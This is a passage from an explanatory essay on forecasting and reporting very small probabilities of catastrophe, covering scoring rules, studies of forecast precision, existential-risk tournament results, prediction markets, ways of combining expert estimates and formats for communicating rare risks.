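Mistakes in the records also matter more for rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool decided how forecasting questions had turned out. Among 10,000 events with a probability of 0.01%, we expect one to happen. If the records wrongly count even one non-event in 1,000 as having happened, they will add about ten false events, and an accurate forecaster's probabilities will seem too low by a factor of about 11.

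### What the usual scores reward

Tournaments mostly judge forecasters by the Brier score. For a forecast of probability p, it is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Lower scores are better on both.

| Forecast | Brier score if nothing happens | Brier score if the event happens | Log score if nothing happens | Log score if the event happens |
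|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0101 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |

Both are *proper* scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, points out that infinitely many rules have this property. They differ in how much a wrong answer costs. If the true probability is q, stating p instead adds (p − q)² to the expected Brier score, and adds

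q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

to the expected log score. When the truth is 0.01% and the forecaster says 1%, the Brier cost is 0.0099², or about 0.0001, and the log cost is

0.0001 × ln(0.01) + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999 / 0.99) = −0.0005 + 0.0099 ≈ 0.0095.

When the truth is 1% and the forecaster says 0.01%, the Brier cost is the same, but the log cost is

0.01 × ln(100) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.9999) = 0.046 − 0.010 = 0.036.

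A tournament that paid £1,000 for each question, minus £1,000 times the Brier score, would give forecasters little reason to work on small probabilities. Saying 1% when the true probability is 0.01%, or the reverse, is an error of a factor of 100, but it would cost the forecaster only about 10 pence on average. Saying 60% when the true probability is 50% would cost £10 on average. A forecaster short of time would therefore do better to write 0% or 1% for the very unlikely events and work on the questions with probabilities nearer 50%.

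The log score does better here. The penalty for saying 60% instead of 50% is 0.020, which is between the penalties for confusing 1% with 0.01% in either direction, so a forecaster has about as much reason to work on the rare event as on the coin toss. But this advantage shrinks at lower probabilities. The penalty for confusing 0.01% with 0.0001% is only 0.00009 or 0.00036, depending on the direction, about a hundredth of the penalty for confusing 1% with 0.01%.

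The log score also penalizes saying 0.01% when the truth is 1% nearly four times as heavily as the opposite mistake. A forecaster who cares only about the average score should still report an honest belief, but one who especially wants to avoid a very bad score has a reason to report a higher probability. Anyone who says 0% risks an infinite penalty. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, describe the rule as "extremely punitive toward missing tiny-probability events".

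MacKay suggests an asymmetric rule that pays earthquake forecasters 1 − p whatever happens and charges them −ln p if an earthquake strikes. Raising a forecast from one in a million to 10% would reduce the normal payment by about a tenth, but cut the charge in an earthquake from 13.8 to 2.3. For small probabilities, this rule is almost the same as the log score plus a fixed payment, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses.

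No scoring rule can remove luck. Suppose the true probability is 1% on every question, and one forecaster says 1% while a rival says 0.01%. Over 100 questions, there is a 37% chance that no events happen, in which case the rival wins on either score. Over 300 questions, that chance falls to 5%. But under the Brier score the rival also wins if exactly one event happens, which raises the rival's chance of winning over 300 questions to 20%. A prize for first place therefore encourages people to report probabilities that are too low. MacKay points out more generally that a winner-takes-all prize gives people a reason to misreport their beliefs even if the underlying score is proper.

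Rare events count for even less in an average score when they are mixed with ordinary questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a probability of 50% and 50 with a probability of 5%. A forecaster who predicts all the 5% questions perfectly but knows nothing about the 50% questions gets an average Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate for the 5% questions, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions, gets about 0.1, which is better.

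Calibration can also mislead because a better-calibrated forecast may be less useful. In another of their examples, 100 cardinals are eligible to become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. One who gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95 is less well calibrated but far more useful.

### Rounding nearly a million forecasts

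One way to test whether the digits in a forecast carry information is to round the forecast and see whether accuracy falls. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) did this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which 1,832 people made on 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a broader category and recalculated the Brier scores.

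| Categories | Average loss of accuracy, all forecasters | Average loss of accuracy, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven unequal ones, as US intelligence agencies define them | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal ones | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three, for low, medium and high confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two, for likely and unlikely | 31.4% | 562% |

The 1.9% loss could be due to chance, but the other losses are statistically clear. People's finer distinctions carried information, at least on questions that closed within a few months. The average forecast came 76 days before the question closed.

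The result for rare events is more mixed. The lowest of the seven equal categories runs from 0% to 14%. Rounding forecasts in this range to the midpoint, about 7%, made the superforecasters' Brier scores 86% worse on average, with a median loss of 32%. Across all forecasters, the average score got 3.4% worse, but the median improved by 0.5%, or by 7.5% with the log score. Many ordinary forecasters seem to have been overconfident when they gave very low numbers, so moving their answers up to 7% did not worsen their scores.

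The superforecasters' loss sounds enormous partly because their original scores were so good. Someone who says 1% for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 7% raises the score to about 0.005, which is 50 times worse but still excellent. Superforecasters lost far less accuracy under the intelligence agencies' scheme, whose bottom category stops at 5%, so much of their loss with the equal categories probably came from rounding forecasts of a few per cent up to 7%.

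In the Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*, Friedman says that forecasters generally gained most from precision "when describing very small probabilities", with the difference between 5% and 2% as the example. The data provide little evidence about lower probabilities. The finest categories in the analysis were whole percentages, and 19% of the forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%. To calculate log scores, the researchers had to change every 0% to 1%, which removes the distinction between 0% and 1%, the one that matters for a catastrophe. The lowest range with a separately reported result is 0% to 14%.

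The average superforecaster's answers supported about 11 equal categories, each about nine percentage points wide, so the study does not show that people can distinguish a hundred levels of probability. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that forecasters used between 22 and 30 different numbers a year on average, so many of them probably drew finer distinctions than the test could confirm.

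Equal-width categories work poorly for rare events because 1% and 0.01% fall into the same one. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* instead rounds the logarithm of the odds and recalculates the log score. With steps of one order of magnitude, 0.3% becomes 0.1%, while 1% and 0.01% are unchanged. Much wider steps would round 1% and 0.01% to the same value. If that rounding made a large set of forecasts no less accurate, the forecasters' distinctions between 1% and 0.01% would have carried no detectable information.

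### The tournament's first 38 answers

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a more recent record, with 38 questions answered by mid-2025 on subjects such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and progress in AI. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

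Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no change looks as good as a careful forecaster on such questions until one of the events occurs.

One unlikely event happened in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The experts' probability was 3.7 times as high, which counts in their favour, but this is one event. The experts did worse on the cost of green hydrogen in 2024. Their median forecast was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

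None of this helped to settle the dispute about extinction, because participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks. Some of those estimates may still be better than others, since many of the questions were badly suited to comparing them. Forecasting Research Institute and Morris had already noticed that the two sides often agreed about the short run while disagreeing strongly about extinction, and where they agreed, the outcome couldn't favour either side.

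The next batch of questions will have answers in 2030. For one question, participants estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters said 1% and experts said 9%. The experts therefore gave a yes nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, while the superforecasters gave a no only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did (99% versus 91%).

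### Tests that need no catastrophe

In September 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute announced a plan to test whether people can compare very small probabilities. It would give top forecasters good incentives, then check whether their judgements were consistent with one another and whether they were accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers knew the truth. The institute was also testing new ways of asking for such probabilities, and suggested that it could try comparison questions, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than the risk of being struck by lightning. Two years later, it still listed "methods for improving low-probability forecasts" among its forthcoming work, and it doesn't appear to have published any results since.

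The announcement gives few details about such tests. The simplest would be to ask the same question again after a few weeks, mixed in with others so that people don't repeat their answers from memory. Researchers would then compare the two answers as a ratio. If an expert's answers to the same question typically differ by a factor of 30, a hundredfold difference between that expert's estimates for two dangers means little. If they differ by a factor of 2, the hundredfold difference at least reflects a stable opinion, though that opinion may be wrong.

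Coherence tests ask about events with a logical connection, such as a catastrophe and the extinctions that would count as one. For this purpose, the questions should come in separate sessions, because people who see all their answers together will tidy them up. It is also worth checking whether answers change by the right amount. If one dam has a 0.01% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of 1,000 similar but independent dams fails is

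1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 9.5%.

An engineer who gives a 0.01% chance that one dam will fail and a 10% chance that at least one of a thousand will fail has passed a demanding test. If the engineer instead answers 1% to both questions, the first answer didn't mean 1%. As with nested events, coherent answers can still all be too high.

Simulated worlds solve this problem because the researchers can calculate the right answer. They could simulate an electricity network a million times. An event with a probability of 0.01% would occur about 100 times, which is enough to measure its probability to within about 20%. Forecasters would study the rules, watch a few hundred runs and estimate the chance of a total blackout. The researchers could score these estimates without waiting for blackouts, because they can calculate the expected loss for each answer from p and q. Karger and colleagues would also use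 such worlds to train forecasters to tell stable systems, which correct their own disturbances, from unstable ones, where a small disturbance can grow out of control.

Researchers already evaluate computer methods in this way. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways to estimate how often small models produce particular words, including words too rare to find by random sampling. Importance sampling did best. Parulekar and Liu then showed that the ranking of such methods can depend on the scoring rule. They designed a proper scoring rule that penalises errors mostly by their ratio, so that mistaking 0.01% for 0.1% counts about as much as mistaking 0.0001% for 0.001%. The rule gives a large but finite penalty for an estimate of zero, and users can choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates. When the two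 errors counted about equally, their own method often beat the strongest alternative. When underestimates counted far more, the alternative could win because it tended to overestimate. Anyone who tests human forecasters in a simulated world will also have to decide how to weigh the two errors, and should do so before seeing the answers.

Simulations are a limited test because they contain only the dangers their programmers put there, whereas much of the risk to the Space Shuttle came from failures that analysts had left out or underestimated. A forecaster who can't tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk in a simulation probably can't do it for AI risks either, but a forecaster who can distinguish simulated risks may still be unable to do it for real ones.

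Pooling many rare events lets researchers test small probabilities against real outcomes. Weather forecasters have some of the best data for this, but even they have too little. *Radar Maxima* (2025) describes a system for forecasting heavy rain that was trained on 13 years of data. Its developers tested it on all of 2024, but found the evidence limited even for rain above 5 millimetres an hour, and weaker for heavier rain.

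Showing that two groups of forecasts differ is much easier than showing that the lower one is exactly right. Suppose researchers collect 3,000 independent events that forecasters give a probability of about 1%, and another 3,000 that they give about 0.01%. If the forecasts are accurate, about 30 events in the first group will happen and probably none in the second. That result would be clear evidence that the forecasters can tell the groups apart. Measuring the true rate of the second group to within 50% would take about 160,000 events. The smaller test is more useful for a decision that depends on whether a risk is nearer 1% or 0.01%, and a few dozen people could share the questions.

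For events too distant to wait for, Karger and colleagues propose *reciprocal scoring*. The organisers divide accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The teams learn within days how close they were, even if the question is about 2100. Karger and colleagues regard this as an imperfect substitute for real outcomes, to be trusted only where it proves useful in other ways. It seems especially risky for tiny probabilities, because if a percentage format pushes everybody towards 1%, both teams will predict 1% and get excellent scores.

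### Why a price near zero is weak evidence

Prediction markets seem to offer another test, since traders lose money when they are wrong. Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, describe the basic contract, which pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 20 cents implies a probability of 20%. There are good reasons not to read a price of 1 cent as a probability of 1%, however, and Aldous and Bruss exclude unlikely events with large consequences from their analysis.

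A trader who believes an event has a 0.01% probability can bet against it by paying 99 cents for a contract that returns $1 if the event doesn't happen. The expected profit is just under 1 cent, or 1%. If the market closes in a year and a savings account pays 4%, the trader will do better to leave the money in the bank. The price of betting on the event then stays at 1 cent, even though the traders may all think the event practically impossible. Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices make betting against it even less attractive.

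The trader must also consider that the market may record the wrong outcome, which Paleka and colleagues say Polymarket has done repeatedly. If the organisers have a 1% chance of wrongly declaring that the event happened, 1 cent is a fair price for a bet on even an impossible event.

A low price is some evidence against a high probability. Someone who thinks the true chance is 10% can buy a contract that pays $1 for 1 cent and expect to get back ten times the stake. So a price of 1 cent in a busy market suggests that few well-funded traders believe 10%, but it hardly helps distinguish 1% from 0.01%. For human extinction, a low price isn't even evidence against a high probability, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings and the contract is therefore worthless to a buyer at any probability.

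### Whether such numbers mean anything

Some people conclude that nobody should state such probabilities. Friedman and colleagues trace this view to John Stuart Mill, who thought probabilities "of no real value" without plenty of reliable data, and John Maynard Keynes, who wrote of such matters that "we simply do not know." They also quote the intelligence scholar Lowenthal, who asked what distinguishes a 7-in-10 chance from a 6-in-10 chance besides greater conviction. Their rounding study is a fair answer to Lowenthal, but it doesn't cover the rare events for which the objection is strongest.

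Aldous and Bruss describe a version of the objection that applies to all unique events. In this version, either such an event has no true probability, or it has one and we can never tell whose guess was closer. They counter that some people do better than others at betting on sport or shares, perhaps by more than luck. But people who forecast extinction can't build up a record the way sports bettors can.

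In 2022, Nassim Taleb and colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade". They argued that success in tournaments does not show how well people forecast extreme events, which can matter more than all the ordinary ones together. Tetlock and colleagues concede a good deal of this in their reply. The tournament organisers had deliberately chosen questions whose probabilities they expected to fall between 10% and 90%. Nobody had tested whether superforecasters' skill extends to extreme risks, and there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. But neither side knows at what probability the benefit ends.

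Tetlock and colleagues reply to the critics that people who refuse to estimate probabilities still have to decide which dangers deserve precautions. Anyone can invent a disaster that genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider might cause. If every such story were enough to stop a technology, hardly any technology would survive. A critic who dismisses some of these stories must be judging them too improbable to matter, even without writing down a probability.

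In their own illustration, forecasters with roughly the skill that superforecasters showed in the tournaments would have to raise the alarm over more than 90% of harmless suspected threats to catch 99% of real ones. If the same rates held for rare dangers, and one suspected threat in 10,000 were real, there would be about 9,000 false alarms for each real threat caught.

Another argument for caution is that people can state small probabilities but may not be able to tell them apart. Forecasting Research Institute and Morris illustrate this with a forecast of 0.000001%. If forecasters can't distinguish that from 0.001%, the argument goes, we should act as though the risk were 0.001%. Stan Pinsent replied that people rarely think about probabilities as small as 0.000001%, so they are probably more likely to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the reverse. If so, raising low forecasts would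 usually make them less accurate. Simulated worlds could test this directly.

The point about implicit probabilities is sound. A government that declines to spend £100 billion on the safety programme described earlier acts as if the risk were below about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,650, provided that it compares costs and benefits in the usual way. But this doesn't show that its advisers know whether the risk is 0.01% or 0.0001%, or that a figure from them would improve the decision. For this decision, they only need to say whether the risk is above or below 1 in 1,650 and how sure they are. If they can't, the government will still have to decide whether to spend the money, and it should know that its advisers couldn't tell it which choice was right.

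## Combining and reporting small probabilities

A government that asks five advisers about the same catastrophe will usually get five numbers, and someone has to turn them into a figure it can use. Suppose the advisers answer 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. The ordinary mean is

(10% + 1% + 0.1% + 0.01% + 0.001%) / 5 = 2.2%.

The median and the *geometric mean* are both 0.1%. The geometric mean is found by averaging the logarithms of the answers (−1, −2, −3, −4 and −5) and converting the result, −3, back into a probability. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the £100 billion safety programme described earlier would return about 37 times its cost at the arithmetic mean of 2.2%, but 1.65 times at 0.1%.

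### What each average assumes

The ordinary mean is correct if exactly one adviser is right and each is equally likely to be that one, so it is the natural choice for calculating expected deaths. But the adviser who said 10% accounts for 90% of the 2.2% mean. Without that answer the mean is 0.28%, so if that adviser misread the question, 2.2% is about eight times too high.

The geometric mean makes sense if all five are estimating the same thing from similar evidence, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. That may be true of five engineers working from the same dam records, but it is much less plausible for people with rival theories of how AI will develop.

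The median shows what a typical adviser thinks. It would stay at 0.1% even if the highest answer rose from 10% to 90%.

These averages also behave differently when an analyst adds up several causes. Suppose one expert gives 1% to a catastrophe caused by AI and 0.01% to one caused by a pandemic, while another gives the reverse. If only one can happen, both experts put the total at 1.01%. The ordinary means are 0.505% for each cause, which add up to 1.01%. The geometric means are 0.1% each, which add up to 0.2%, about a fifth of the experts' total.

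With the ordinary mean, by contrast, the result depends on whether the analyst averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose the five advisers learn a fact that is ten times more likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Updating their mean of 2.2% gives 18.5%, but updating each answer first and then averaging gives 12.6%. The order makes no difference with the geometric mean of the odds, which is 0.102% for the original five answers.

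Simon French showed that no fixed rule for combining probabilities can meet two reasonable conditions of consistency (cited in O'Hagan 2019, *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*). The analyst therefore has to choose the average that suits the purpose, preferably before seeing the answers.

### When someone answers zero

If the adviser with the lowest estimate says 0 instead of 0.001%, the mean is still 2.2% and the median is still 0.1%, but the geometric mean falls to zero, whatever the other four advisers say.

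Leaving out the zero gives a geometric mean of 0.32%, about three times what it was before. This result is even stranger, because the group's estimate has gone up after its most optimistic adviser became more optimistic.

Another common fix is to replace the zero with a very small number, but the result then depends on which one.

| Number used instead of zero | Geometric mean | Does the £100 billion programme pay for itself? |
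|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | Yes |
| 1 in a million | 0.063% | Only just |
| 1 in a billion | 0.016% | No |
| 1 in a quadrillion | 0.001% | No |

Nobody asked the adviser to choose between a millionth and a quadrillionth, yet that choice now decides how the government spends £100 billion.

A literal zero would also mean that no evidence could change the adviser's mind, since zero odds multiplied by anything are still zero. The interviewer should ask whether the adviser means "impossible" or "too small to bother with", and if it's the second, ask for an upper limit on the probability. If it is too late to ask, the analyst can report the mean and median, say how many people answered zero, and include the geometric mean only if the report also states what number replaced the zeros.

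### How far apart the tournament's answers were

The five answers in the example span four orders of magnitude, but answers in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were much further apart. A forum analysis of the published data compared 88 superforecasters' probabilities of extinction caused by AI by 2100. The highest was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer, which must have been 1 in 100 billion or less because no probability can exceed 100%. Some superforecasters answered exactly zero, which the analysis plotted as 1 in a quadrillion because a logarithmic graph can't show zero.

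The 29 AI experts' answers were closer together. Most lay between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, and two were far lower. But the same experts' probabilities of extinction by 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude. The 15 specialists in general existential risk gave probabilities for 2100 that differed by only one or two orders of magnitude.

The analysis gives the same medians for AI extinction as the tournament's report, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. Its count of 88 superforecasters also fits the report's total of 89. (The organisers' post *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, apparently with the numbers swapped.) But the analysis puts the nuclear specialists' median for extinction by nuclear war at 3%, compared with about 0.5% in the report. It also says the public's median for extinction from any cause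 fell to 1 in 30 million, when it fell to 1 in 15 million and the lower figure was for AI extinction. Neither mistake affects the spread of the superforecasters' answers, but that spread is worth recalculating from the data before relying on it.

With answers like these, the few highest would largely determine the mean, and how the zeros are handled could determine the geometric mean. The median of 0.38% avoids both problems, but it doesn't show that some superforecasters thought the risk was a billion times smaller.

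### Weighting the experts

One response to such disagreement is to give more weight to experts who have done well on similar questions. The best-known method comes from Roger Cooke, who asks experts to estimate *seed variables*, quantities whose true values the organisers already know, and weights the experts by how well they do.

*Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions* (Hanea and Nane, 2019) describes how this works for events that either happen or don't. The analyst sorts an expert's probabilities into ten ranges, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and for each range compares the share of events that happened with the range's midpoint. The analyst measures the gap with the formula given earlier for the penalty for a wrong forecast under the log score, using the share as q and the midpoint as p. Each gap is then multiplied by twice the number of events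 in its range, and the results are added up. A smaller total means a better calibration score.

An expert who correctly gives each of 100 events a 0.01% probability will probably see none of them happen. But the expert loses marks, because the lowest range has a midpoint of 5% and the method therefore uses an expected count of about five. Narrower ranges would fix this but require far more questions. Under one rule of thumb, each range needs enough events that at least four should happen, which means 80 events for a midpoint of 5%, 400 for 1% and 40,000 for 0.01%. Hanea and Nane consider even 100 questions unrealistic for most studies. They propose a score that works with fewer questions, but 20 events that didn't happen provide little evidence about a 0.01% probability, whichever score is used.

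According to O'Hagan, Cooke's weights have done better than equal weights, but the comparisons mostly used some seed variables to predict others, not the quantities the experts had been hired to judge. For extinction, there would be even less basis for such weights, since accuracy on the tournament's first 38 questions was almost unrelated to long-run estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to look for a relationship again when the 2030 questions have answers.

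Giving a high answer less weight also reduces its influence less than one might expect. If the adviser who said 10% gets a weight of 5% instead of 20%, and the others share the rest equally, the mean falls from 2.2% to 0.76%. Even with a weight of 1%, that adviser alone would keep the mean above 0.1%.

### Bringing the experts together

The Sheffield framework, which O'Hagan helped develop, combines judgements through discussion instead of a formula. Four to eight experts receive a file of the relevant evidence and write down their judgements privately. A facilitator then reveals the judgements, asks the experts to explain their differences, and makes sure the quieter ones are heard.

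At the end, the experts must agree on what a *rational impartial observer* would believe after seeing their answers and listening to the discussion, though they can still disagree with one another. O'Hagan reports that groups have never failed to do this. This approach also gives the final figure a clear meaning, as the belief of an imagined but reasonable person, whereas a mathematical average may not be anyone's belief.

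In discussion, junior experts may defer to senior ones, and the wish for consensus can make a group overconfident. In one British workshop, five experts judged how much the rate of long-term illness among people over 85 would change by 2035. Only one had privately given a rise of more than 4% a probability below 25%, but the group settled on 20%. O'Hagan, who ran the workshop, says the experts had reasons for this but regrets that the official record omits those reasons.

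The framework produces ranges for quantities such as illness rates, so we would have to adapt it for a probability of 0.01%. Our five advisers might discover during the discussion that the one who said 10% had a different event in mind, which averaging their answers would not have revealed. They might also find that they understand each other and still disagree, as the tournament's participants mostly did. In that case, the report should give both the observer's figure and the private answers.

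In a third approach, called Delphi, the experts stay anonymous, see a summary of everyone's answers and can revise their own before the analyst takes an average. O'Hagan says nobody can yet tell which approach is most accurate, because a fair test would need many real experts and many questions.

### How readers judge the number

The format of a probability affects how large it seems. In one experiment from *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, British adults rated five risks of death, from 0.1% to 20%, on a slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk". Each person saw the risks in a single format. For risks of 1% or more, average ratings were higher than for percentages by about 30 points out of 100 for the 1-in-X format, 13 points for cases in 1,000, and 10 points for cases in 100. The differences were smaller at 0.1%.

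The 1-in-X format also makes risks hard to compare, because X gets larger as the risk gets smaller. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023) warn in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* that some readers may think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. They recommend using the same denominator for every risk, for example by writing 1%, 0.01% and 0.0001% as 10,000, 100 and 1 in a million.

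Schneider and colleagues add that frequencies may be more useful than percentages below 1%, where percentages need decimals. Another of the COVID-19 experiments gives this some support: among people who read their result as plain text, the odds of correctly reporting the percentage were about three times as high for those shown 2% as for those shown 0.01%. When the question asked for deaths out of 10,000, the size of the risk made no clear difference. However, *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Raftery, 2014) cites an experiment in which people understood weather forecasts better as probabilities than as frequencies, so it is safest to give both.

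Decimals can also make a risk estimate slightly less believable. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, showed 3,422 American adults an invented lifetime risk of kidney cancer, either 2% or a nearby figure with up to three decimals, such as 1.9% or 2.133%. The share who found the estimate highly believable was 7 to 10 percentage points higher with the whole number, and people also remembered it better. The researchers recommend rounding to whole numbers, which is sensible near 2% but would turn 0.01% into zero. Writing 0.01% as "100 in a million" avoids both the decimal and the rounding.

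Readers may also judge a risk by its description instead of its number. In a COVID-19 survey of 700 people, researchers deliberately paired some risks with the wrong patients. Participants rated a 0.1% risk for an 85-year-old man with diabetes and a heart condition higher than a 20% risk for a healthy 30-year-old man. Readers could easily respond similarly to the words "human extinction", giving them more weight than the probability.

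A report should also give the probability of the event that the decision depends on. Raftery describes an experiment in which people decided whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots. They made few mistakes when told the probability of winds above 20 knots, and many more when told the probability of winds below 20 knots. For a catastrophe, this means reporting the 0.01% chance that it happens rather than the 99.99% chance that it doesn't.

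### Charts and risk matrices

Many people dislike logarithmic charts, the obvious way to show 1% and 0.01% together. In interviews for the COVID-19 study, 21 of 29 people, including health professionals, found a logarithmic scale confusing or unfair. One complained that it was "not TO scale".

The experiment that followed was less discouraging. The researchers showed people a 12% risk on a logarithmic or a linear scale and found no significant difference in how large it seemed, how much it worried them or how well they felt they understood it. Trust averaged 4.01 out of 7 for the logarithmic scale and 4.22 for the linear one. The paper's discussion describes this difference as significant, but the reported p-value is 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers had also planned to show a 0.1% risk, but a mistake in the graphic invalidated that part, so the experiment provides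 little evidence about risks below 1%, where the two scales differ most.

Many organisations use a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested designs based on the UK's National Risk Register, in which each step up the scale means roughly a fivefold increase. In the second experiment, 1,273 people answered 18 questions comparing risks, which were shown on a matrix or in text with the steps labelled either 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. People who saw the labels from 1 to 5 averaged 7.61 correct answers, and those who saw the labels from 1 to 625 averaged 10.39. The advantage remained when the researchers removed the questions that people could answer just by reading the larger labels.

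The register's bottom band covers everything under 0.2%, so better labels can't separate the risks within it. Four more bands, each a fifth of the one above, would extend the scale down to about 0.0003%. If the lowest label were still 1, the highest would be 390,625, and nobody has tested whether readers would find such labels helpful. For a handful of risks, a table of counts in a million is probably clearer.

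### Deciding when the order of magnitude is unknown

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a risk is 0.001% or 0.000001%, and the report should say so. The proposal mentioned earlier, to act as though the larger figure were right, is a good approximation if both are about equally plausible, since their average is about 0.0005%, half the larger figure. But if the larger figure has only a 1% chance of being right, the weighted average is about 0.000011%, and acting on 0.001% exaggerates the risk by a factor of about 90.

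The proposal resembles the *precautionary principle*, which calls for action against serious threats even without scientific certainty. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2019) proves that two versions of the principle conflict with conditions that seem reasonable for any rule about risky policies. Both versions are meant to avoid absolutism, because a rule that forbade every increase in catastrophic risk, however tiny, would forbid almost everything.

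One version of the rule ignores differences in risk that are too small to matter. A regulator could make 100 successive cuts to a safety budget, each of which saves £1 billion and raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. If the rule ignores a difference of that size, the regulator should prefer each new budget to the one before. But the last budget carries one percentage point more risk than the original, which the rule does count, so the regulator should also prefer the original budget to the last one, which makes the preferences circular.

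The other version ignores any risk below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.01%, and a regulator considers 100 products that each carry an independent 0.009% risk of catastrophe. Every product passes on its own, but together they carry a risk of about 0.9%. Stefánsson points out that a planner who follows such a rule can't safely evaluate policies one by one and would have to consider them all at once, which is impossible. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2020) rejects all thresholds for ignoring small risks, partly because they can lead us to ignore a certain death. If a machine will kill one randomly chosen person out of ten million, someone is certain to die even though each person's risk is only 1 in 10 million.

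A similar chain undermines the proposal to act on the larger of two risks that we can't tell apart. If an adviser can't distinguish 0.001% from 0.01%, 0.01% from 0.1%, or 0.1% from 1%, applying the proposal repeatedly means treating a 0.001% risk as a 1% risk. Defenders of precaution can reply that they reject one of Stefánsson's conditions, or that they use the principle only when they can't compare likelihoods at all. A government can't use either reply to decide what to do about a risk that could be 1% or 0.01%.

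Working out the decision for each order of magnitude is more practical, as this table does for the £100 billion programme. In the last column, the cost can be up to ten times the benefit, a possible ceiling mentioned in HSE's guidance.

| Probability of the catastrophe | Expected deaths avoided | Value of the benefit | Worth it if the benefit must cover the cost? | Worth it if the cost may be ten times the benefit? |
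|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 million | £16.5 trillion | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 1 million | £1.65 trillion | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | £165 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | £16.5 billion | No | Yes |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | £1.65 billion | No | No |

The government needs to know whether the risk is above or below about 0.06%, or 0.006% if it accepts the more cautious standard. It doesn't need to settle whether the risk is 10% or 0.1%, because both are above either threshold. If another programme achieved the same reduction for £1 billion, it would pass in every row, and the government could fund it without resolving the disagreement about the risk.

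A government that wants to be cautious can also choose a high estimate openly. The International Whaling Commission did something similar when it set hunting limits for bowhead whales. Its scientists calculated a range for how many whales hunters could take without shrinking the population, then recommended the 5th percentile, which had a 5% chance of being too high. Raftery reports that the commission used this approach successfully for ten years, while the whale population grew and the Inuit hunt continued. Everyone could see that the caution came from the choice of percentile, and the scientists' estimates stayed honest.

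### A worked report entry

The entry below uses the same five advisers, the last of whom gave a probability of zero. It lists the mean first because the government will use the mean to calculate expected deaths.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | An engineered pandemic kills at least one billion people within five years of the first case |
| Window | 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2050 |
| Format | Open text, with decimals and 1-in-X answers allowed; no example probabilities shown; asked again later as a number of cases in a million |
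| Individual answers | A: 10%; B: 1%; C: 0.1%; D: 0.01%; E: 0 |
| Zeros | One. When asked, E said "not impossible, but below 1 in a million" |
| Combined figure | Mean 2.2%, or about 22,000 in a million; median 0.1%, or 1,000 in a million |
| Sensitivity | A accounts for 90% of the mean; without A, it is 0.28%. Counting E as 0 or as 1 in a million makes no visible difference to the mean or median |
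| Range | From below 0.0001% to 10%, at least five orders of magnitude. This is the spread of the answers, not a 95% interval |
| Main disagreement | A expects the tools for making viruses to become widely available; D and E expect controls on genetic material to prevent this |
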